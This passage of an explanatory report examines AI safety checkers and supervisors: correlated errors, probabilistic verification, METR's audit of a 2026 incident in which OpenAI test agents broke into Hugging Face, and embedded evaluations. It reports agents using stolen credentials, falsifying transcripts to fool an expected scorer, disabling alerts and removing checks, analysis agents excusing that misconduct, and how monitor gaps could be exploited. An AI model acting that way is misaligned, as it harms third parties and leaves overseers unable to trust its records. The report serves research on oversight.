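The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if the failures were independent. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to safety checkers. Suppose one unsafe call in ten is hard to detect, and each checker has a 55% chance of missing a hard call and a 5% chance of missing any other unsafe call. Each checker misses 10% of unsafe calls on average, so two checkers would both miss 1% if their errors were independent. In fact they both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, even though neither checker influences the other.

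Adding checkers and taking a majority vote can even raise the miss rate. In this example, three voters miss 6.4% of unsafe calls and five miss 6.0%, but 21 miss about 6.8%, and with very many voters the miss rate approaches 10% again. On the hard calls, more than half of all checkers are wrong, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. If any one of five checkers could block a call, only 5% of the hard calls would get through. But if each checker had an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, together they would block 23% of harmless calls.

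Eckhardt and Lee also doubt that a single correlation can describe joint failures, because their probability varies from input to input. The correlation in the earlier table is likewise an average over a particular mixture of calls. An attacker who sent only hard calls would get past both checkers 30% of the time instead of 3.25%.

An operator could measure the joint miss rate directly, but confirming a low rate requires a very large test. By the rule of three, showing that two checkers jointly miss at most one unsafe call in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted calls with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. They also find the other arguments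 for that assumption too weak to replace experiments.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two wrong models matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

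These numbers don't translate directly into the correlation between two safety checkers. If a checker can only say "safe" or "unsafe", there is just one wrong answer, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes this into account. For verdicts with two options and no probabilities, it is

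$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. On the unsafe calls in the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 makes the classifier and the supervisor both right on 78% and both wrong on 8%. The observed share is therefore 86% and the expected share is 74%, so the measure is 0.12 / 0.26 = 0.46. Independent checkers would score 0.

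Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because models were only slightly more alike on hard questions than on easy ones. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy.

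Both studies used multiple-choice tests, so the effect may be larger or smaller for judgements about an agent's actions. They also predate the current models, but GPT-6 repeated nearly all the apparent errors that JEV made with complete confidence, which suggests the same effect.

Choosing a supervisor from a different developer helps only a little. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. The effect was larger on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a pair with the same company and the same base architecture would agree about 54% of the time, compared with 40% for a pair that shared neither. Among the coding agents' programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

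Even a modest reduction in correlation could help. If a change of developer lowered the correlation in the invented example from 0.5 to 0.4, the supervisor would catch 32 of the classifier's misses instead of 20. But the operator should measure the change, because models from different developers can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

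Models also tend to grade similar models too leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after allowing for the models' actual accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The likely reason, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A supervisor used to estimate the error rate of a similar classifier may therefore produce an estimate that is too low.

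### A second layer of a different kind

A different source of evidence may reduce shared errors more than a different developer does. Caper, for example, observes what a command does, so it can catch dangers that every checker reading only the command's text would miss. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for ways in which parts could fail together and change their designs to prevent it, instead of relying on duplication alone.

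*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, 2012) analyses another useful combination, a complex checker that is sometimes wrong and one so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of attempts to delete a production database. A short rule is also supposed to block every such attempt, and engineers who have studied it think there is a 5% chance it contains a mistake.

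If the rule is perfect, no deletion gets through, and if it isn't, at worst it fails whenever the classifier does. The chance that an attempt gets through is therefore at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. We can multiply the probabilities because whether the rule contains a mistake doesn't change from call to call, so it can't be correlated with which calls the classifier misses.

The engineers could still be wrong about both numbers for the same reason, for example if they overlooked one way of deleting a database. The argument also applies only to the cases the rule is meant to cover. It offers little support for using a second language model, because nobody could reasonably claim that a language model has a 95% chance of never making a mistake.

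### How a wrong label becomes a rule

Errors can also reach the classifier through repairs. Suppose a coding agent tries to upload a crash log to an outside debugging service. The classifier correctly blocks the upload because the log contains customers' email addresses. The supervisor sees the file's name but not its contents, and labels the block a false alarm. A developer then patches the classifier to allow such uploads and adds the case to the regression suite, with "allow" as the expected verdict.

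Months later, another developer improves the classifier's ability to recognise personal data. The new version blocks the upload, so it fails the regression test and can't be released. The developer will probably assume the test is right and adjust the classifier to pass it, which would carry the supervisor's mistake into the new version.

This chain is plausible but not documented. The invented example shows how many mistakes could enter it. A supervisor with independent errors would wrongly clear about 180 of the unsafe calls that the classifier had blocked. If developers then made the classifier allow those calls, it would miss 28% of unsafe calls instead of 10%. The supervisor would make even more mistakes in the other direction, by flagging harmless calls that the classifier had allowed. Only one in 619 of its flags on allowed calls would be correct, so nearly every patch made directly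 from a flag would block harmless work.

Training a model on many labels can reduce the effect of mistakes in them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones in 15 language tasks. Some test questions were ones the small model got wrong but the large model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model still answered 72% of these questions correctly, evidently because it relied partly on what it already knew. It also tended to gain more from the training when the two models' mistakes were less alike. This is reassuring about scattered mistakes, but if the supervisor always labels one kind of dangerous call as safe, the classifier may well learn the pattern. A patch written for a single case lacks this protection even against scattered mistakes, because it applies one label directly.

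Even correct repairs can leave the two layers with the same blind spots. Suppose the supervisor finds 80 of the classifier's 100 misses, and developers fix them all. The remaining 20 are the ones the supervisor can't recognise. If the same kinds of call recur the next month, the supervisor will find nothing, and the classifier will appear perfect. Knight and Leveson suggest a similar explanation for their results, that testing may have removed the mistakes only one programmer made and left the ones several shared.

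Knight and Leveson also warn against running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree, a shortcut some engineers had recommended. Such a test can't find a mistake that both versions make. Likewise, a regression suite can't find mistakes the classifier shares with the supervisor if the supervisor supplies the suite's labels and the developers train the classifier to match them.

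An operator can limit the damage by setting aside some cases and never using them for patches or training. People with access to the files and records should label these cases. When an update fails a regression test, someone should recheck the test's label as well as the update.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

An update to one layer can cause errors in another, unchanged layer. Suppose the enforcement layer escalates every verdict with a confidence below 90%. The developers then improve the component's calibration by temperature scaling with a constant of 2. The verdicts stay the same, but the enforcement layer now escalates every verdict whose confidence was below 98.8% before the update. To escalate the same cases as before, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 90% to 75%.

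In that example, the mistake would show up as a sharp rise in escalations. An update that made the component more confident would be more dangerous, because it would shorten the escalation queue and people could mistake that for progress.

Cascades have the same weakness. If developers replace the first judge in Jung and colleagues' cascade, different cases reach the second judge, so the guarantee for its old threshold no longer holds.

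Two checkers can miss more unsafe calls together even after each one improves, if their mistakes become more correlated. In an invented example, the classifier misses 10% of unsafe calls, the supervisor misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.2, so both miss 4.4% of unsafe calls. Newer models reduce the individual miss rates to 8% and 15%, but the correlation rises to 0.5, and the joint miss rate increases to 6.0%. Goel and colleagues' finding about more capable models makes this a realistic risk, and testing the two models separately would show only the improvements.

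Malomgré and Simoens therefore put corrections, new thresholds and regression test results into a single release, so that an installation can't receive a patch without its matching thresholds. They also propose watching for changes in calibration, and in the mix of decisions after each new version of the agent. These measures should catch mismatches between versions. To catch a rise in correlation, the operator would also have to retest the supervisor on the classifier's misses.

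### Carrying probabilities through a chain of actions

Even with a single checker, uncertainty can build up over the steps of a task. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send out anything based on confidential messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. If the enforcement layer applies a 50% cut-off to each message, it treats both as not confidential. But the chance that at least one of them is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

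*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps such probabilities until the agent is about to do something risky. In the paper's example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, joins the result to a second file and sends everything to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and the second has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

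Sensitive data leaks if the first file contains some and the redaction fails, or if the second file contains some. If these events are independent, the first kind of leak has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. Without that assumption, the total could be as high as 30%. The redaction tool might fail only on files with sensitive data, which raises the 9% to 10%, and those failures might never coincide with sensitive data in the second file, which leaves no overlap to subtract. If the company blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more, it would send the files if it assumed independence but block them if it used the upper bound.

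The gap can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the second run will probably miss any name the first run missed, so the chance of failure stays at about 10%. It would fall to 1% if the two runs failed independently.

To find the worst case automatically, developers write the policy and the effect of each tool as logical rules, such as "a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive". The software uses these rules to link the agent's steps into a graph, in which each new fact depends on at most two earlier ones. It then searches for the combination of dependencies that makes a violation most likely while fitting all the individual probabilities. An exact search would consider $2^n$ combinations for $n$ facts, which is too slow while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. This approximation may overstate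 the worst case but never understates it. Developers who know how some of the errors are related can add that information to get a tighter bound.

In tests on recorded agent tasks, the method blocked every task whose worst case exceeded the limit, and took less than a third of a second on average. A simulation that used the same upper limits on the probabilities but assumed independence failed to block 4% to 17% of the terminal-command tasks whose worst case exceeded the limit. But when the files tended to be sensitive together, assuming independence overstated the danger, and at the strictest limit 39% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, so the tests show that the calculation works, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

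In the invented example, the worst-case joint miss rate for the classifier and supervisor is 10%, the same as for the classifier alone. Anyone using the method would therefore have to assume that the supervisor catches none of the calls the classifier misses, until somebody had measured how often both miss the same call.

This caution becomes a problem in long tasks. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100% in the worst case, compared with 64% if the risks are independent. The system would then have to block the action or ask a person, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests for approval would tire users.

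The method also can't correct errors in its inputs. If the second file's true chance of being sensitive is 60% and the classifier reports 20%, the calculated limit is still 30%, although the true risk could be as high as 70%. Developers estimate a tool's failure rate from labelled examples, so labelling errors carry over into the result. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't affect these failure rates, but someone who controls a document may be able to phrase it so that the redaction tool misses sensitive information. The method also needs a rule for what each tool does, and developers can't write one in advance for a script that the agent writes during the task.

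## What evidence is there that an AI supervisor can be trusted?

An operator can rely on a supervisor's verdicts only if four things hold, and each of them can fail separately.

| Part of trust | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The supervisor judges correctly when it has the facts | Give it cases with known answers |
| Independence | It doesn't repeat the mistakes of the system it judges or favour that system | Test it on cases that system got wrong, and compare it with people or unrelated models |
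| Integrity of records | The logs and transcripts it reads are true and complete | Compare them with a second record that the agent can't alter |
| Coverage | The agent's activity reaches it, and early enough to matter | Sample the activity from another source and check how much of it the supervisor saw |

Suppose that 95% of unsafe calls reach a supervisor, that the records are accurate for 93% of those, and that the supervisor recognises 80% of the unsafe calls that reach it with accurate records. If these failures are unrelated, it catches about 71% of all unsafe calls. But an agent that can choose which calls to hide will hide the unsafe ones, so even a small gap in the coverage or the records could contain most of the unsafe calls.

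### AI auditors after the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a detailed case of AI systems auditing other AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

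Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 27 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

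METR calls these copies of GPT-5.6 Sol "analysis agents". They made twelve passes over the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a report for the investigators. The analysis agents judged other agents directly rather than a safety component's verdicts, but a supervisor that audits a component has to read the same kind of evidence.

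METR used random samples to test how complete its transcripts were. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. METR drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and an analysis agent could match only three of those 15 to a sender in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave METR a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely sender for six more.

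METR concludes that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of the activity being missing. The sample also came only from the main board, so it couldn't show how much the agents communicated elsewhere, though other searches suggested that only a small share of their communication happened there.

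The coverage test also showed a weakness in the analysis agents' competence. The analysis agent identified who wrote three of the 15 messages, while OpenAI identified six by searching the original transcripts more thoroughly. The agents were better at estimating when each action took place, which they did from the nearest known times. METR checked this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test covered only stretches where known times were fairly frequent.

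Most of the work had no answer key of this kind. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A pass that looked for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR discovered this during follow-up work, and a pass designed to look for it led to at least 96 cases. Hall and Thompson's auditors were good at recognising reward hacking when they knew to look for it, but METR's investigators didn't know in advance what to look for.

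The investigators checked as much as they could, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve passes, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But nobody had that much time, so the realistic alternative to using the agents was for people to read a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

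### Agents that expected an auditor

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts to mislead an AI scorer, which they believed would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so expecting one was enough to give the agents a reason to falsify the evidence.

All the falsified entries that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no agent that had managed to edit its transcript afterwards, though many tried. This is only moderately reassuring, because a good enough forgery would look like an ordinary entry. METR argues that if agents had produced such forgeries, it would have expected to see some intermediate cases too. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the analysis agents would have noticed those cases.

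There is more doubt about the message board, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over machines that ran the system storing it, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

Having both the board and the transcripts helped. When an analysis agent traced a message on the board to the action in a transcript that wrote it, each record confirmed the other, and someone would have had to alter both to hide the message.

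### A reviewer that takes the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol was closely related to the agents it reviewed. About 5% of them were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, described as if it were a routine test. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. Its review made the account worse by suggesting that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission and the submitting agent might, as far as it knew, have had the owner's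 permission. Analysis agents also chose many of the anecdotes in the investigation, so METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

The leniency in METR's case may be an example of self-preference, a model's leniency towards its own output or that of related models. Goel and colleagues found a comparable leniency towards similar models. We can't tell how much of the leniency in METR's case arose because the models were related, since no unrelated model did the same work. Any model might adopt an agent's viewpoint after reading a very long record of the agent's reasoning.

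To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need at least two families of model, with a judge from each family reviewing misconduct by both. Suppose people have labelled the cases and the judges miss these shares of them (the figures are invented):

| | Misconduct by family A | Misconduct by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 30% missed | 20% missed |
| Judge from family B | 22% missed | 24% missed |

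The judge from family A misses ten percentage points more of its own family's misconduct than of family B's. A difference in how hard the misconduct is to spot can't fully explain this, because the judge from family B misses two points less of family A's misconduct than of its own family's. On average, the judges are six points more lenient towards their own family. Testing only the first judge would have put the bias at ten points.

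Deception by the analysis agents would be worse than leniency, and METR says that its method was not robust to agents that deceive. In the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR worries that reading the transcripts could have made the analysis agents more inclined to collude. METR noticed no lies, but isn't confident that it would have detected them. People could reread some transcripts at random, but reading 30 in full, at a million tokens each, would take about 1,250 hours. If an analysis agent had concealed something in 13 of the 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those 13 only about one time in four.

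An AI supervisor's job is to report misconduct by other systems. In one pass, METR looked for agents that did so without being asked. It found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack, but none did. These agents had their own tasks and hadn't been told to supervise the others, so a model with that role might behave differently. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that agents will report one another unprompted.

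### Monitoring agents inside the companies

AI companies also use models to monitor the agents their own staff work with. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, called offline monitoring, in which a monitor flags items in transcripts of the agents' work and people review them.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. It also reports that Anthropic has several layers of monitoring, in which people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

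A monitor that covers 99.9% of a million calls misses 1,000 of them, as many as all the unsafe calls in the invented example. The danger depends on why it misses them. If logging fails at random, the monitor will miss about one of the 1,000 unsafe calls. If agents can choose to work through a tool that the monitor doesn't log, it could miss all of them.

The delay is a more obvious limit. If a session lasts two hours and the review arrives half an hour after it ends, nobody learns of a harmful action in the first minute until about two and a half hours later. That may be soon enough to reverse a bad code change, but not to stop a data leak.

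People seem to do little of the supervision at Anthropic. If the thirty summaries were a random sample, finding no problems in a week would show only that fewer than about 10% of sessions contained one, by the rule of three. If the automated layers choose the sessions instead, people depend on those layers to have noticed a problem. People also read a summary instead of the transcript, and if a model wrote the summary, it could leave out the malicious part, as the write-up did in METR's investigation.

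In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It also describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. A misunderstood instruction can therefore keep alerts from reaching a supervisor as effectively as an attack can.

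OpenAI also runs auditor agents, which change a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misconduct, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect the same behaviour. As with planted cases, OpenAI knows what the monitors should find, but its post gives no figures for how much they caught.

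### How working safeguards can get worse

A monitor that does well in such tests can still fail because of how people use it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by applying three established hazard analysis methods to a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally. These methods are designed to find accidents caused by the way parts interact, even when no single part has failed.

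An order to stop an agent may come too late to prevent damage. The alert may be slow to reach the person in charge, or that person may recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's procedure to be followed. Late monitoring also weakens code review. A person normally has to approve an agent's code before it joins the company's codebase, but may make that decision before the monitor's risk score arrives.

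METR's timeline of the July incident describes a different failure, a fairly quick response that didn't go far enough. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal software repository. OpenAI investigated, addressed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and replaced the repository with a fresh one, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. It restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages in the new repository.

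Carlucci and colleagues also write that when a developer switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly while the monitor's settings still fit the old model. The monitor's past catch rate is then poor evidence of its competence, and the developer needs to test the monitor on the new model's transcripts before relying on it.

Reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the explanation an agent submits with its code before reading the code itself. They then tend to check the code against the explanation instead of judging it afresh. Carlucci and colleagues expect this even from careful reviewers who have enough time. They didn't test it on people, but METR's analysis agents had a similar weakness. A developer could withhold the explanation, as Anthropic does with its classifier, but METR's earlier monitors were worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't read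 the agent's reasoning. A reviewer could instead record a verdict based on the actions alone, then read the explanation and say whether it changed the verdict and why.

Coverage can shrink through a series of sensible decisions. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, grant exceptions to permissions, and keep the same review requirements while agents write more code. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so the safeguards may all weaken together. Removing a rule because it has caught nothing is especially risky when the misconduct it targets is rare. If such misconduct happens once every two years on average, even a rule that always catches it has a 61% chance of catching nothing in its first year.

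Someone also has to be able to act on what a monitor finds. Carlucci and colleagues examined published safety frameworks and laws and found one named role that can expand a model's deployment before an audit is complete, but none with the authority to cut it back. The companies may have given someone this authority without publishing it.

These findings are best treated as possible problems to check for. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions of how safeguards are meant to operate, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and haven't confirmed that the problems occur at any company. Their method for finding gradual decline also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. The July agents were trying to deceive a scorer, so the analysis leaves out an important part of the danger. To find out whether safeguards are declining, they want developers to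 track figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of permission exceptions, publish summaries, and show an auditor the full data in confidence.

### Letting outsiders check

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside groups that will work with the company.

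Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. It will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls or those of their successors. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
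- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

How strongly the evidence supports the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that models have attempted subversion. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2% if monitors would detect subversion 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would detect it 20% of the time.

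The July incident offers some support for the fourth claim. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence in one of its passes that they planned to manipulate that reasoning to fool the scorer. But the pass could find such a plan only if an agent had written it down, so it doesn't show whether a more careful agent could be detected.

The other three assessments bear less directly on whether monitors work. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with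 four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers had not verified this. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

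Critics say the assessors have far less access than an OpenAI employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on OpenAI's approved list. In September, Apollo Research had itself argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Mowshowitz objects that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

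METR's summer investigation suggests that these limits matter. The first transcripts it received contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It got the rest because it could measure how much was missing, ask staff how they had compiled the data, and request more. An assessor with a fixed scope might discover a similar gap but be unable to get the missing data.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The material it offers includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which together reveal far more than an outsider could learn by testing a finished model.

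The publication rules also affect how much the public can learn. Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for something to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo's team for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

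Because the assessors have the right to report a refusal, readers can distinguish a clean result from a question the assessors couldn't investigate. But if OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. According to thezvi, Transluce can't share any results about internal-only models with the public.

Anthropic, by contrast, has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit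 organisations that would use their own funding.

Separate funding removes only some of the pressure on an auditor. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it needs good relations with AI companies to get access. It writes that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed the pressure, readers can take it into account.

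## Can the chain of supervisors end anywhere?

If an operator can rely on a checker only after another checker has approved it, no finite chain of checkers is enough, because nothing has checked the one at the top.

Extra layers can still help despite this regress. In the invented example, the classifier misses 100 unsafe calls. If each further layer independently catches 80% of the calls that got past the earlier ones, 20 remain after one layer, 4 after two and about 1 after three, even though nothing checks the top layer. But if ten of the 100 calls get past every layer, and the 80% rate applies only to the other 90, 28 remain after one layer, about 14 after two, and never fewer than ten. To rule out such calls, the operator needs a reason for trust other than another similar checker's verdict.

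The chain might end in people or institutions that have something to lose if they make a mistake, or in a mechanism simple enough to verify completely. It might also have no end, with the layers checking one another in a circle.

### Paying the monitor to look

A person at the end of the chain can be lazy or dishonest, so economists ask what would give that person a reason to check properly. For firms, Alchian and Demsetz's 1972 answer was to make the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else and so loses money when the workers slack. A company that runs AI agents is in roughly this position, since it keeps the profits from their work. But it doesn't bear the whole loss when an agent leaks customers' data, so it has less reason to check than the customers would like.

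In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that rewards the monitor for accuracy. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title uses a restaurant as an example. The owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays the same wage whatever he reports, he can also skip counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

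The payments depend on how often the owner plants a violation. In Rahman's example, the monitor's effort costs 1 and the owner secretly tells the worker to slack on 10% of days. The monitor earns 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for correctly reporting work, 1/0.1 = 10 for correctly reporting slacking, and nothing for a wrong report. A monitor who looks earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. A monitor who always makes the same report without looking also earns 1 on average. Guessing therefore earns no more than looking, and slightly higher payments make looking strictly better.

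If the owner plants a violation on one day in 1,000, the payment for catching it rises to 1,000. The scheme fails if the owner never plants violations, because a monitor who expects the worker to work has no reason to check, and the worker then has no reason to work.

Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut whose reports are statistically indistinguishable from those of honest counting, whatever anyone does to the till. Ann can't detect the shortcut, but she doesn't need to, because it reveals theft just as well. Bob might then find a shortcut to the shortcut, but under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions, the series of profitable, undetectable shortcuts must end. However, it is demanding to require that the reports match whatever anyone does, since a shortcut that works as well as honest counting when Ann takes banknotes might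 fail when a waiter forges a bill.

The operator of an AI supervisor shouldn't copy Ann's contract exactly. Under that contract, Bob loses his wage if he reports a real theft on a night when Ann took nothing. This does no harm in the theory, because the scheme deters everyone from stealing. But an AI agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, and if developers marked the supervisor wrong whenever it flagged an action they hadn't planted, they would train it to ignore real unsafe actions.

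### Monitors who take bribes

Rahman's contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instructions, because both can then rest and collect their pay. Rahman replies that keeping the secret is stable too, but the contract doesn't rule out the outcome in which both rest.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies collusion along a longer chain. One monitor may accuse a suspect, the next may accuse that monitor of inventing the charge, and so on. Any monitor who discovers that the previous one lied can take a bribe to hide the lie.

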